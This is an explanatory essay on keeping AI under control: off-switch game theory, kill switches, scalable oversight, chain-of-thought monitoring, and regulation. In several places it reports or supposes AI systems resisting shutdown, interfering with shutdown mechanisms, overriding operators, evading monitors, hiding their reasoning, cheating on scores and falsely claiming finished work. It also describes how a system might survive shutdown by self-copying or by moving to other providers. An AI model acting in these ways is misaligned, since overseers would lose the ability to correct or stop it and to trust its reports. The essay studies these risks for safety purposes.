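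"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. Suppose carrying is worth 10, sorting 6, and an interrupted trip nothing. If it rains half the time, trips outside are worth an average of 5, so the robot may stick to sorting even on dry days.

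Whether interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors depends on how it learns. *Q-learning*, a common method, calculates a move's value from the best action that could follow it. The best action outside is carrying boxes, so going outside keeps its value of 10 however often someone interrupts. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, even if a person forced it on the robot. This gives going outside a value of 5, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong changed Sarsa to use the action the robot would have chosen without interruption, which brings the value back to 10.

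*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) calls a learning agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. The paper proves that Q-learning already has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. It also proves that an ideal learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can have it. When MIRI announced the paper, it welcomed the result as a new approach to corrigibility.

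The proofs describe what an agent learns in the long run, given enough uninterrupted practice to find out what works. They do not cover how it behaves before then, or systems trained by other methods. Groups of robots are also harder, since interrupting one changes what the others experience and therefore learn. A safely interruptible agent has not learned that interruptions are bad, but it has no positive reason to keep the switch working. Utility indifference also failed to provide one.

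Orseau and Armstrong had worked out how to train a warehouse robot so that frequent use of its off switch would not teach it to stay away from the person holding the switch. The BBC reported the work in June 2016 under the headline "Google developing kill switch for AI", but the researchers had not developed the switch itself, which anyone can fit to a robot. Their interruptions were also temporary, since the robot goes back to work when the rain stops. The researchers had themselves written about an operator pressing a red button, so the newspapers did not invent the image.

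### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stay on because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) argues that such a machine treats being switched off as unrelated to whether it is doing any good. The paper instead considers a machine that is trying to serve a person but isn't sure how. The person presses the switch for a reason, so the machine can learn something from her decision.

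In their game, the machine considers an action whose value to the human is V. The human knows V, but the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine can act at once, which is worth E[V], the average of V over those probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer*, which means that it announces the action and waits. A rational human then allows the action if V is positive and presses the switch if V is negative, so the result is V or 0, whichever is larger. The machine therefore gains

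E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

by deferring instead of taking the better of its other two options. This is never negative, because max(V, 0) is at least as large as both V and 0 in every case, and so is its average. The gain is above zero whenever the machine thinks that V could be positive or negative. Statisticians know the same result as a theorem about information, which says that a free and reliable answer can never make a decision worse on average.

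Suppose a machine that looks after an orchard is thinking of cutting down an old tree. If the owner would like more light, this is worth +10 to her. If she is fond of the tree, it is worth −8. The machine thinks the two are equally likely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) pictures this uncertainty as an opening move by "Nature", which picks the value at random. Then

- acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1
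- switching off is worth 0
- deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The machine gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. It doesn't have to value obedience or its own shutdown, since it defers only because the owner knows something it wants to know. If the switch instead shut the machine down at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the machine would do better to act, which is worth 1.

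People make mistakes, though. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way she feels about the tree. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e = 5 − 9e.

This is more than 1 only while e is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent, so an owner who is wrong half the time is of no use to the machine. A careless owner can still be worth asking if the machine is very unsure, but when the machine is more confident, the owner must make far fewer mistakes to be worth asking.

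| Machine's confidence that V = +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Gain | Deferring is better only if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.990 | 0.008 | 0.08% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of mistakes, in which people err less often when more is at stake. In this model, the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−V/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 4, the orchard owner allows a good felling about 92 per cent of the time and a bad one about 12 per cent. Deferring is then worth about 4.1, still well above 1.

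A machine should not always defer, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else aboard. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A machine designed on these principles would treat an adult the same way if the machine itself judged her decisions to be poor enough.

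*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the machine has to estimate the human's preferences from signals she sends. The machine never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about her preferences. As the table shows, even that uncertainty may not be enough. The practical advice is to avoid machine-learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty. The analysis assumes that both players know the machine's initial beliefs, which real users would rarely know.

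### Russell's proposal and the objections to it

In *Human Compatible*, Russell extended the off-switch game into a programme for the whole field. Designers normally give a machine an objective and have it find the best way to achieve it. He proposed instead that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do. This would also help with his older worry about variables that designers leave out of the objective. A machine that divides water between a farm and a stream would not know whether anyone cared about the stream, so it would have a reason to ask before draining it.

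One objection is that the machine will stop asking as it learns. At 99 per cent confidence, the orchard machine gains only 0.08 from deferring to a perfect owner. If it loses 0.1 by waiting for her answer, it cuts down the tree without asking. Russell's supporters can reply that a machine with good grounds for such confidence would be right 99 times in 100. That is a good answer if the confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine's confidence is unjustified.

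A machine can be confident and wrong because its designers gave it a poor model of what people want. Suppose the orchard machine considers only light and timber, and so calculates that felling the tree must be worth either +10 or +4. In fact, the owner planted the tree in memory of her father, and felling it would be worth −8. Both values the machine considers are positive, so when she reaches for the switch, it concludes that she has made a mistake and that it should stop her, even though its goal is still to serve her.

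Soares and colleagues had raised this objection before the off-switch game existed. They imagined designers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain what brings satisfaction, expecting that they can complain if something goes wrong. The machine would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about the means, but its rule for learning what counts as satisfaction is as fixed as any other objective. Its uncertainty therefore protects people only against mistakes that its model allows for.

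A machine may also have information that people lack. Suppose that a warning light comes on in a factory, and that switching the machine off is worth 0. Seven times in ten the danger is real, and carrying on would be worth −8. Three times in ten the sensor is faulty, and carrying on would be worth +10. An operator who sees only the light expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6 from carrying on, so she rationally switches the machine off. If the machine can detect that the sensor is faulty, it can expect 10 from carrying on and 0 from deferring to her. It then has a reason to override her, even though they have the same goal and neither has made a mistake.

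Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, analysed games of this kind in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. More surprisingly, a limited ability to send messages can make the machine defer less often. In the factory, overriding the operator does give her a better result. But she can't tell a machine that knows the sensor is faulty from one that wrongly believes it is, or from one that says so for reasons of its own, and this seems to me the weak point of the programme.

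An operator who wants a switch that works every time may prefer a machine that ranks obedience above being useful. Recent work on provable corrigibility takes this approach by scoring safety separately from performance, and proves that the safety scores dominate even if the machine estimates them imperfectly. Suppose that the task is worth at most 1 and a working switch is worth 10. The machine will then never accept the certain loss of the switch, whatever it might gain on the task. It might still accept a 1 per cent risk to the switch, an expected loss of 0.1, for a gain of 0.2 on the task. Giving the switch strict priority would rule this out, but the machine might then spend all its time checking the switch, a danger that Soares and colleagues had noticed. The proofs also have the same limit as those about harm, because no algorithm can verify the safety of every agent that someone has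 tampered with, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

All these designs assume that somebody can write the machine's scoring rule or set its initial uncertainty, but developers of trained networks can do neither directly. In tests, some current models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

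### The physical switch

If operators can't be sure a machine will cooperate, they need a switch that works without its cooperation. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, says shutting down a system in one building "could be trivially easy". Someone could pull the plug or block the internet connection. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Hussein Abbass considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and practice when the operator fully controls a centralised system. He expects this to be much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

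Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in Exame's *'Botão para desligar a IA' enfrenta desafios técnicos e regulatórios nos EUA* (2026) that many commercial AI systems run on computers in several data centres, so there may be no single machine to turn off. The operators would have to find every place where the system was running and get the shutdown command to each one. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that data centres have backup systems to save their work during an outage. Engineers have spent years making sure that a local failure does not interrupt the service, which can also make it harder to shut down deliberately.

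Switching off an AI is harder still if it has copied itself. The security researcher Nicolas Papernot told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that if an AI spread a computer worm, people would have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". If they had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of ten copies, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of stopping all of a thousand. On average, ten of the thousand would survive, and each could start copying again. Toner also suggests that a very capable system might copy parts of itself elsewhere, or leave instructions online that teach other systems to disable the switch. Exame presents these as risks that experts discuss, and does not claim that current systems can do all this unaided.

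A frontier model needs far more memory than a home computer has, which limits where a full copy could hide. But an agent can use a model that runs elsewhere. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its memory and instructions and connects it to tools. He says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can send its requests to another company's, and then to one abroad. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop the agent. Without that guarantee, providers might still stop an agent that relies on commercial models, because it needs an account with each of them. They could agree to close its accounts, if they could tell which ones to close.

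Cutting grid power does not necessarily shut down a data centre. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people have already identified. Even then, they consider the grid a weak backstop, and a cut would also face legal obstacles.

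More selective switches exist. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that people can intervene at many levels, from a single network address or chip up to an entire data centre. Broader interventions cause more disruption. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can stop one request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can do little about an agent that has obtained other credentials.

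Axios also cites a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. If licences expired every day, an escaped copy of an AI running on such a chip would stop within a day, even if nobody knew where it was. But the chips would have to replace those already in use, and Exame reports that building in such a mechanism would take years and require the United States and China to cooperate.

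Without anything of this kind, the options for stopping a widely distributed machine are drastic. *Import AI 436*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), summarises a RAND study of three: setting off nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics on the ground, attacking the internet itself, and using other AI systems to fight the machine. Clark notes that these would do enormous collateral damage and might not work, and concludes that humanity would probably lose such a fight at present.

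Much smaller shutdowns can also be too disruptive to use. Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become harder as companies and public institutions come to depend on AI, because their legitimate work would stop too. A hospital that schedules its operations with the same model would have to go back to scheduling them by hand, possibly within minutes. Its managers would want strong evidence of danger before they agreed to a shutdown, and an operator who waits for that evidence may act too late.

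The switch itself could become a target for hackers. In Exame's report, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the US National Security Agency, compares it to a back door, a hidden way into a computer system. A hacker who found a flaw in it could interfere with the AI or shut down a service that thousands of businesses rely on. Nguyen adds that a switch is effective only if the people responsible can follow everything the AI is doing, which they cannot always do today. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went unnoticed there for three days.

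## Can people oversee work that they cannot check themselves?

An operator with a working off switch still has to recognise bad work to know when to use it. The people who train a system need the same skill, because training rewards whatever they approve. If they can't tell good answers from bad ones, they can't correct the system or teach it to do better. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that people use, often with help from other AI systems, to supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

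Suppose a system's reports contain 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and training removes whatever they catch. The next reports contain 5 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones. They look much better, and the reviewers will probably trust them more, but nearly two thirds of the remaining errors are subtle ones that reviewers usually miss. A more capable system also takes on harder work, where more of the errors are subtle.

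Some work is hard to do but easy to check, like a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. Other work is hard to check as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it does not. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people rarely misjudge whether a photograph contains one. The difficult tasks for oversight are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

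Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that judging whether a new AI is safe to release is a task of this kind. Experts can share a mistaken belief for a long time, as nineteenth-century physicists did about the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Physicists eventually corrected it through new experiments and a better theory. AI developers may not get that chance, because they might not discover that a system is dangerous until after they release it.

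### Breaking the work into parts

One proposal is to divide a question until each part is small enough for someone to check. Suppose an AI designs a bridge and no single inspector can judge the whole design. The inspectors ask whether the loads are right, whether the steel is strong enough and whether the calculations are correct. They keep dividing each question until the parts are as small as whether a table gives the correct strength for a certain bolt. AI systems that people already trust can do much of the dividing and checking. The answers to the small questions then determine the answers to the larger ones.

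A related method, process supervision, rewards each correct step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites research showing that this gives a stronger training signal. Process supervision also avoids rewarding a system that reaches the right answer through a mistake.

Dividing a question works well for the bolts but less well for a safety assessment, because some of the parts still need judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose researchers conclude from each of ten studies that a new model is safe, and they are twice as likely to reach that conclusion if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A developer who starts with even odds and treats the studies as independent will calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. But if all ten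 studies rely on the same untested theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would make the odds only 2 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this can mislead people even if the uncertainty stated in each study is correct, and that existing methods of dividing a task don't handle it well.

### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having AI systems check each other. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, each points out flaws in the other's case, and a person decides which is right. In training, the winner gets the reward. If one system says a company's accounts are in order, and the other replies that the payment on page 212 also appears on page 340, the person has to read only two pages to check this. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

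The early experiments gave mixed results. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but part of the benefit may have come from the quotations themselves. A 2024 study found that when everyone had the same information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

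Recent results are better for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They chose judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. But the judges were choosing between two statements, so even after a debate they did only a little better than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy further, to 65.3 per cent.

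AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments on programming and logic problems, one model proposed an answer and another criticised it before a weaker judge. In three of five combinations of models, this led the judge to approve 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single round of criticism brought nearly all of the benefit.

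Debate therefore seems to work best when the judge can check the point in dispute, as with the two payments. It is much less clear that debate would help with questions of judgement. Even trained judges have biases, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), and a system rewarded for winning may learn to appeal to them. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge during training, and another in which training by debate made a model less likely to cheat for reward than a standard method did.

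### A weaker model guarding a stronger one

People can also have an AI they trust supervise a more capable one they don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work, using four games between an overseer and an opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Each model received two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

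1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and then worked out how skill in each game rose with general ability. In a simple counting game, models below a certain level of general ability could not play properly. Above that level, skill rose steadily until models found the perfect strategy and could improve no further.

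The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one secret enemy among them | Helped both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
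| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helped the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a deliberately hidden fault in a program | Helped the opponent more than the inspector | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helped the monitor but hardly the opponent | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. As the gap widens, the estimate for Debate settles at about 50 per cent, and those for the other games generally fall further.

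These figures already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so smaller steps help only if the overseer has a sufficient advantage to begin with. Suppose each extra point of general ability gives either player one more point of skill at the game, and equally capable players are evenly matched. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With a model halfway between, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and both succeed less than 6 per cent of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds half the time, while two smaller steps succeed 76 per cent of the time each, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time.

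The games are better evidence of which kinds of supervision favour the overseer than of how often real supervision would fail. The opponents were models told to play that role, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden faults were often obvious to human readers, and more capable models did not hide them better, though they were more likely to produce a fault that worked. The chain also assumes that its steps are independent. A real overseer could have advantages that the games did not include, such as better tools or more time. On the other hand, the researchers always knew which player was the secret enemy, whereas a company that misses a fault in its AI's work may never find out that its supervision failed.

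### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, which gives people something to check besides the answer. A second model, the monitor, can read this reasoning and alert a person if it finds, for example, a plan to falsify a test result. The person can then see that something is wrong even if they cannot judge the finished work. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

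*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) identifies five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must write out its reasoning and be unable to do difficult tasks without doing so. People must be able to read the text. The text must reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour when the text reveals it. The monitor must also learn more from the text than it could from the model's actions alone.

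Some of these conditions have recently become harder to meet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor answered questions about what a model had done after seeing its reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tests. A monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

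Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that none could reliably follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time for chains of thought of similar length, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability removes one reason to be confident that a model couldn't hide its thinking, though it isn't evidence that Astra does so in ordinary use.

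OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to harmful acts that take little thought. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. If a monitor that used to catch 80 per cent of misbehaviour now caught only 40 per cent, the number of flags would halve even if the model behaved no better. The improved results from watching actions make it less likely that a weaker monitor explains the whole difference.

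Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this and is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Google DeepMind has said that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still readable. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three companies publishes measurements for all five conditions.

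Developers can weaken monitoring by using it in training. If they penalise a model for writing down a bad intention, it may learn to stop writing the intention down and still act on it. They therefore have to leave some alarming reasoning unpenalised if they want the model's reasoning to keep revealing its intentions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that in a year monitoring will very probably no longer do what developers now expect of it. OpenAI is less definite, but says that similar declines in how well future models can be monitored would probably make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

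### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers instead of relying on what it writes, an approach called *interpretability*. For example, they might give a model thousands of statements that they know to be true or false, record its internal numbers for each, and look for a pattern that separates the true ones from the false ones. They can then look for the same pattern when the model makes a claim they cannot check.

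It is hard to know what the pattern means. In the researchers' examples, people believe every true statement, so the pattern might track what people believe instead of what is true. The two would differ only on questions that people get wrong, which are the questions the researchers need help with. Interpretability can still provide useful warnings, especially if its results conflict with a model's output. OpenAI is investigating it as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, but doesn't know whether the alternatives it is studying will be enough to preserve its confidence as models improve.

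### AI systems as safety researchers

Oversight might keep up with capability if AI systems could do much of the oversight research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea on ten known faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned.

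The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. It multiplied the results of three to five tests, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and another model checked their code for shortcuts.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents knew nothing about and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. For deception, the agents covered 85 per cent of the distance and the humans 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. But each human had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result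 was the best of about 150 attempts. The study does not present this as a direct comparison.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus then scored 65 per cent on alignment, against 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, though the two were very close in ability.

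The agents' success depended on tests that people had already built, so they had no way to target faults that nobody had discovered. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Its original title described automated researchers as able to "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but the later title covers only well-characterised failures. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

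Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to go wrong on fuzzy tasks even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Current models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29 per cent of the time. People can easily catch these false claims because they know the tasks were impossible, but they may have no comparable knowledge when an AI overstates the evidence that its successor is safe.

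### Supervising people who know more

Optimists can point out that people already supervise experts without checking most of their work. A patient cannot do her surgeon's job, and few company directors could design the products their engineers make. But the patient can ask how earlier operations went, get a second opinion, and sue if the surgeon is careless.

Much of this applies to AI, at least where the results soon become visible. A company can judge its AI's sales forecasts at the end of each month without understanding how the AI made them. It can also test the AI in ways that no employer can test a person, by giving it the same case a hundred times with its memory erased, mixing in cases with known answers and examining its internal numbers. Researchers can study the problem in advance by having non-experts supervise an AI on questions that experts can later mark. Ajeya Cotra proposed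 such experiments in 2021.

The second opinion is harder to replace. Another surgeon trained elsewhere will probably make different mistakes, but two copies of a model are likely to make the same ones. Models from different companies may share some mistakes too, because they learn from much of the same text. AI errors may also be unlike human ones, so an experienced reviewer may not know where to look. She also won't have time to read everything if a thousand agents are producing the work. A good record is weaker evidence for an AI, since it might behave well only while it expects people to be checking.

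The patient also relies on other surgeons who can tell when a colleague has done the operation badly. People with the same expertise as a human-level AI could still judge its work, if they had time to examine a fair sample of it. No human could judge the work of a superintelligence whose reasoning was beyond every expert, so people would have to rely on other AI systems to do it. They would first need good reasons to trust those systems.

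## Can regulation keep advanced AI under control?

New laws could make developers use the existing methods for controlling AI, and could forbid systems for which no method is good enough, but they would not provide better methods. People who cannot check an AI company's work might rely on institutions similar to those that protect patients, who often cannot judge a surgeon's work and rely partly on the law. It lets patients sue, requires surgeons to hold a licence, and makes hospitals report certain deaths.

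### Proposals from 2015 to 2017

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explained why regulators would find AI harder to deal with than nuclear power or cars. Inspectors can easily find a nuclear plant, which has a large site and a large staff, but someone can do AI research in a dorm room. The people working on a program may also live far apart. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries changed the code of one free machine-learning library. Those who write a component may never learn what others build with it. A company can also keep its program's code secret, whereas mechanics understand how a car's 30,000 or so parts fit together. If one country's rules became too strict, a company could move its research abroad.

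Courts act after the harm. Because a system that keeps learning is shaped partly by what happens to it after it leaves its makers, a judge may decide that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and the victims may get nothing. A court also can't help much if the machine is still out of control. Scherer distinguished a loss of *local* control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of *general* control, when no human can.

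He still thought regulation was possible, because large companies were taking over the field. If powerful AI needed enormous computing power, only governments and big corporations could build it, and regulators could easily find them. This has proved largely right for frontier models, which developers train in very large data centres. It is less true after training, because some developers publish their models for anyone with suitable hardware to download and modify.

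Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but have no power to ban uncertified ones. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove that a company had been negligent. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face *strict liability*, which means that they pay for the harm even if they were careful. If an uncertified scheduling program wrecked a hospital's operating lists, for example, the hospital could claim its whole loss from the developer, the seller or the operator, and whichever of them paid would have to recover the others' shares. This liability would give sellers a strong reason to ask for a certificate. To get one, a developer would hand over its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests.

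Liability is a good incentive as long as the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution, even one that would prevent the full $10 billion of expected damage. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a stricter system might be necessary, like the US system for new drugs, which companies cannot sell without approval.

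His scheme also exempted testing from strict liability if developers followed the agency's rules, which might forbid tests on networked computers. The breaches of 2026 all happened during tests. Anthropic had mistakenly left its test environment open to the internet, so it would probably have lost the exemption. OpenAI had a working barrier with an unknown flaw, so it might have kept the exemption, and its victims would then have had to prove negligence.

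Oren Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to regulate what AI systems do, such as how safely they drive, and leave research alone. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought Elon Musk's talk of an existential threat was alarmist. He offered three rules to replace Asimov's, which Design World, an engineering magazine, listed:

1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
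2. It must clearly disclose that it is not human.
3. It must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

The first rule is the most relevant to control, because it would stop a company from excusing a crime by blaming its AI. California's attorney general is now suing OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents, so a court may soon decide whether to apply something close to Etzioni's rule. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) objected to the third rule in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that people would need AI to know all about them to get its benefits.

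None of the three rules limits how capable a system may be or covers what to do with one that disobeys. Etzioni dealt with disobedience separately by requiring every AI to have an "impregnable" off switch, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee one in a machine that resists. He called the rules "sound but far from complete".

The American government was also cautious. On 12 October 2016, after a series of public workshops, the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. One of its aims was to adapt existing rules, such as those for automated vehicles, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) noted that the report did not call for broad regulation of AI. But the report did conclude that people who build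 AI must make sure it is "governable" and stays consistent with human values, as quoted in EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The White House report put general AI decades away, which explains much of its restraint. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, complained that the report compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. In remarks quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), President Obama told Wired that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", but he saw some prudence in working out benchmarks that would show it was approaching. A regulator would need such benchmarks to know when stricter rules should begin.

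### The case for waiting

Others thought that early rules would do more harm than good. The Conversation's *Does regulating artificial intelligence save humanity or just stifle innovation?* (2017) pointed out that the United States had deliberately left the early internet alone, and that businesses such as Musk's PayPal grew up under ordinary laws against theft and fraud. It argued that AI developers likewise needed time to work without fearing a ban on their product. The American Action Forum's *Which Policies Will Foster the Growth of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) advised governments to intervene only where they could show a benefit. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, warned that overly strict liability could also hold back innovation, an objection that applies to Scherer's scheme as well as to outright bans.

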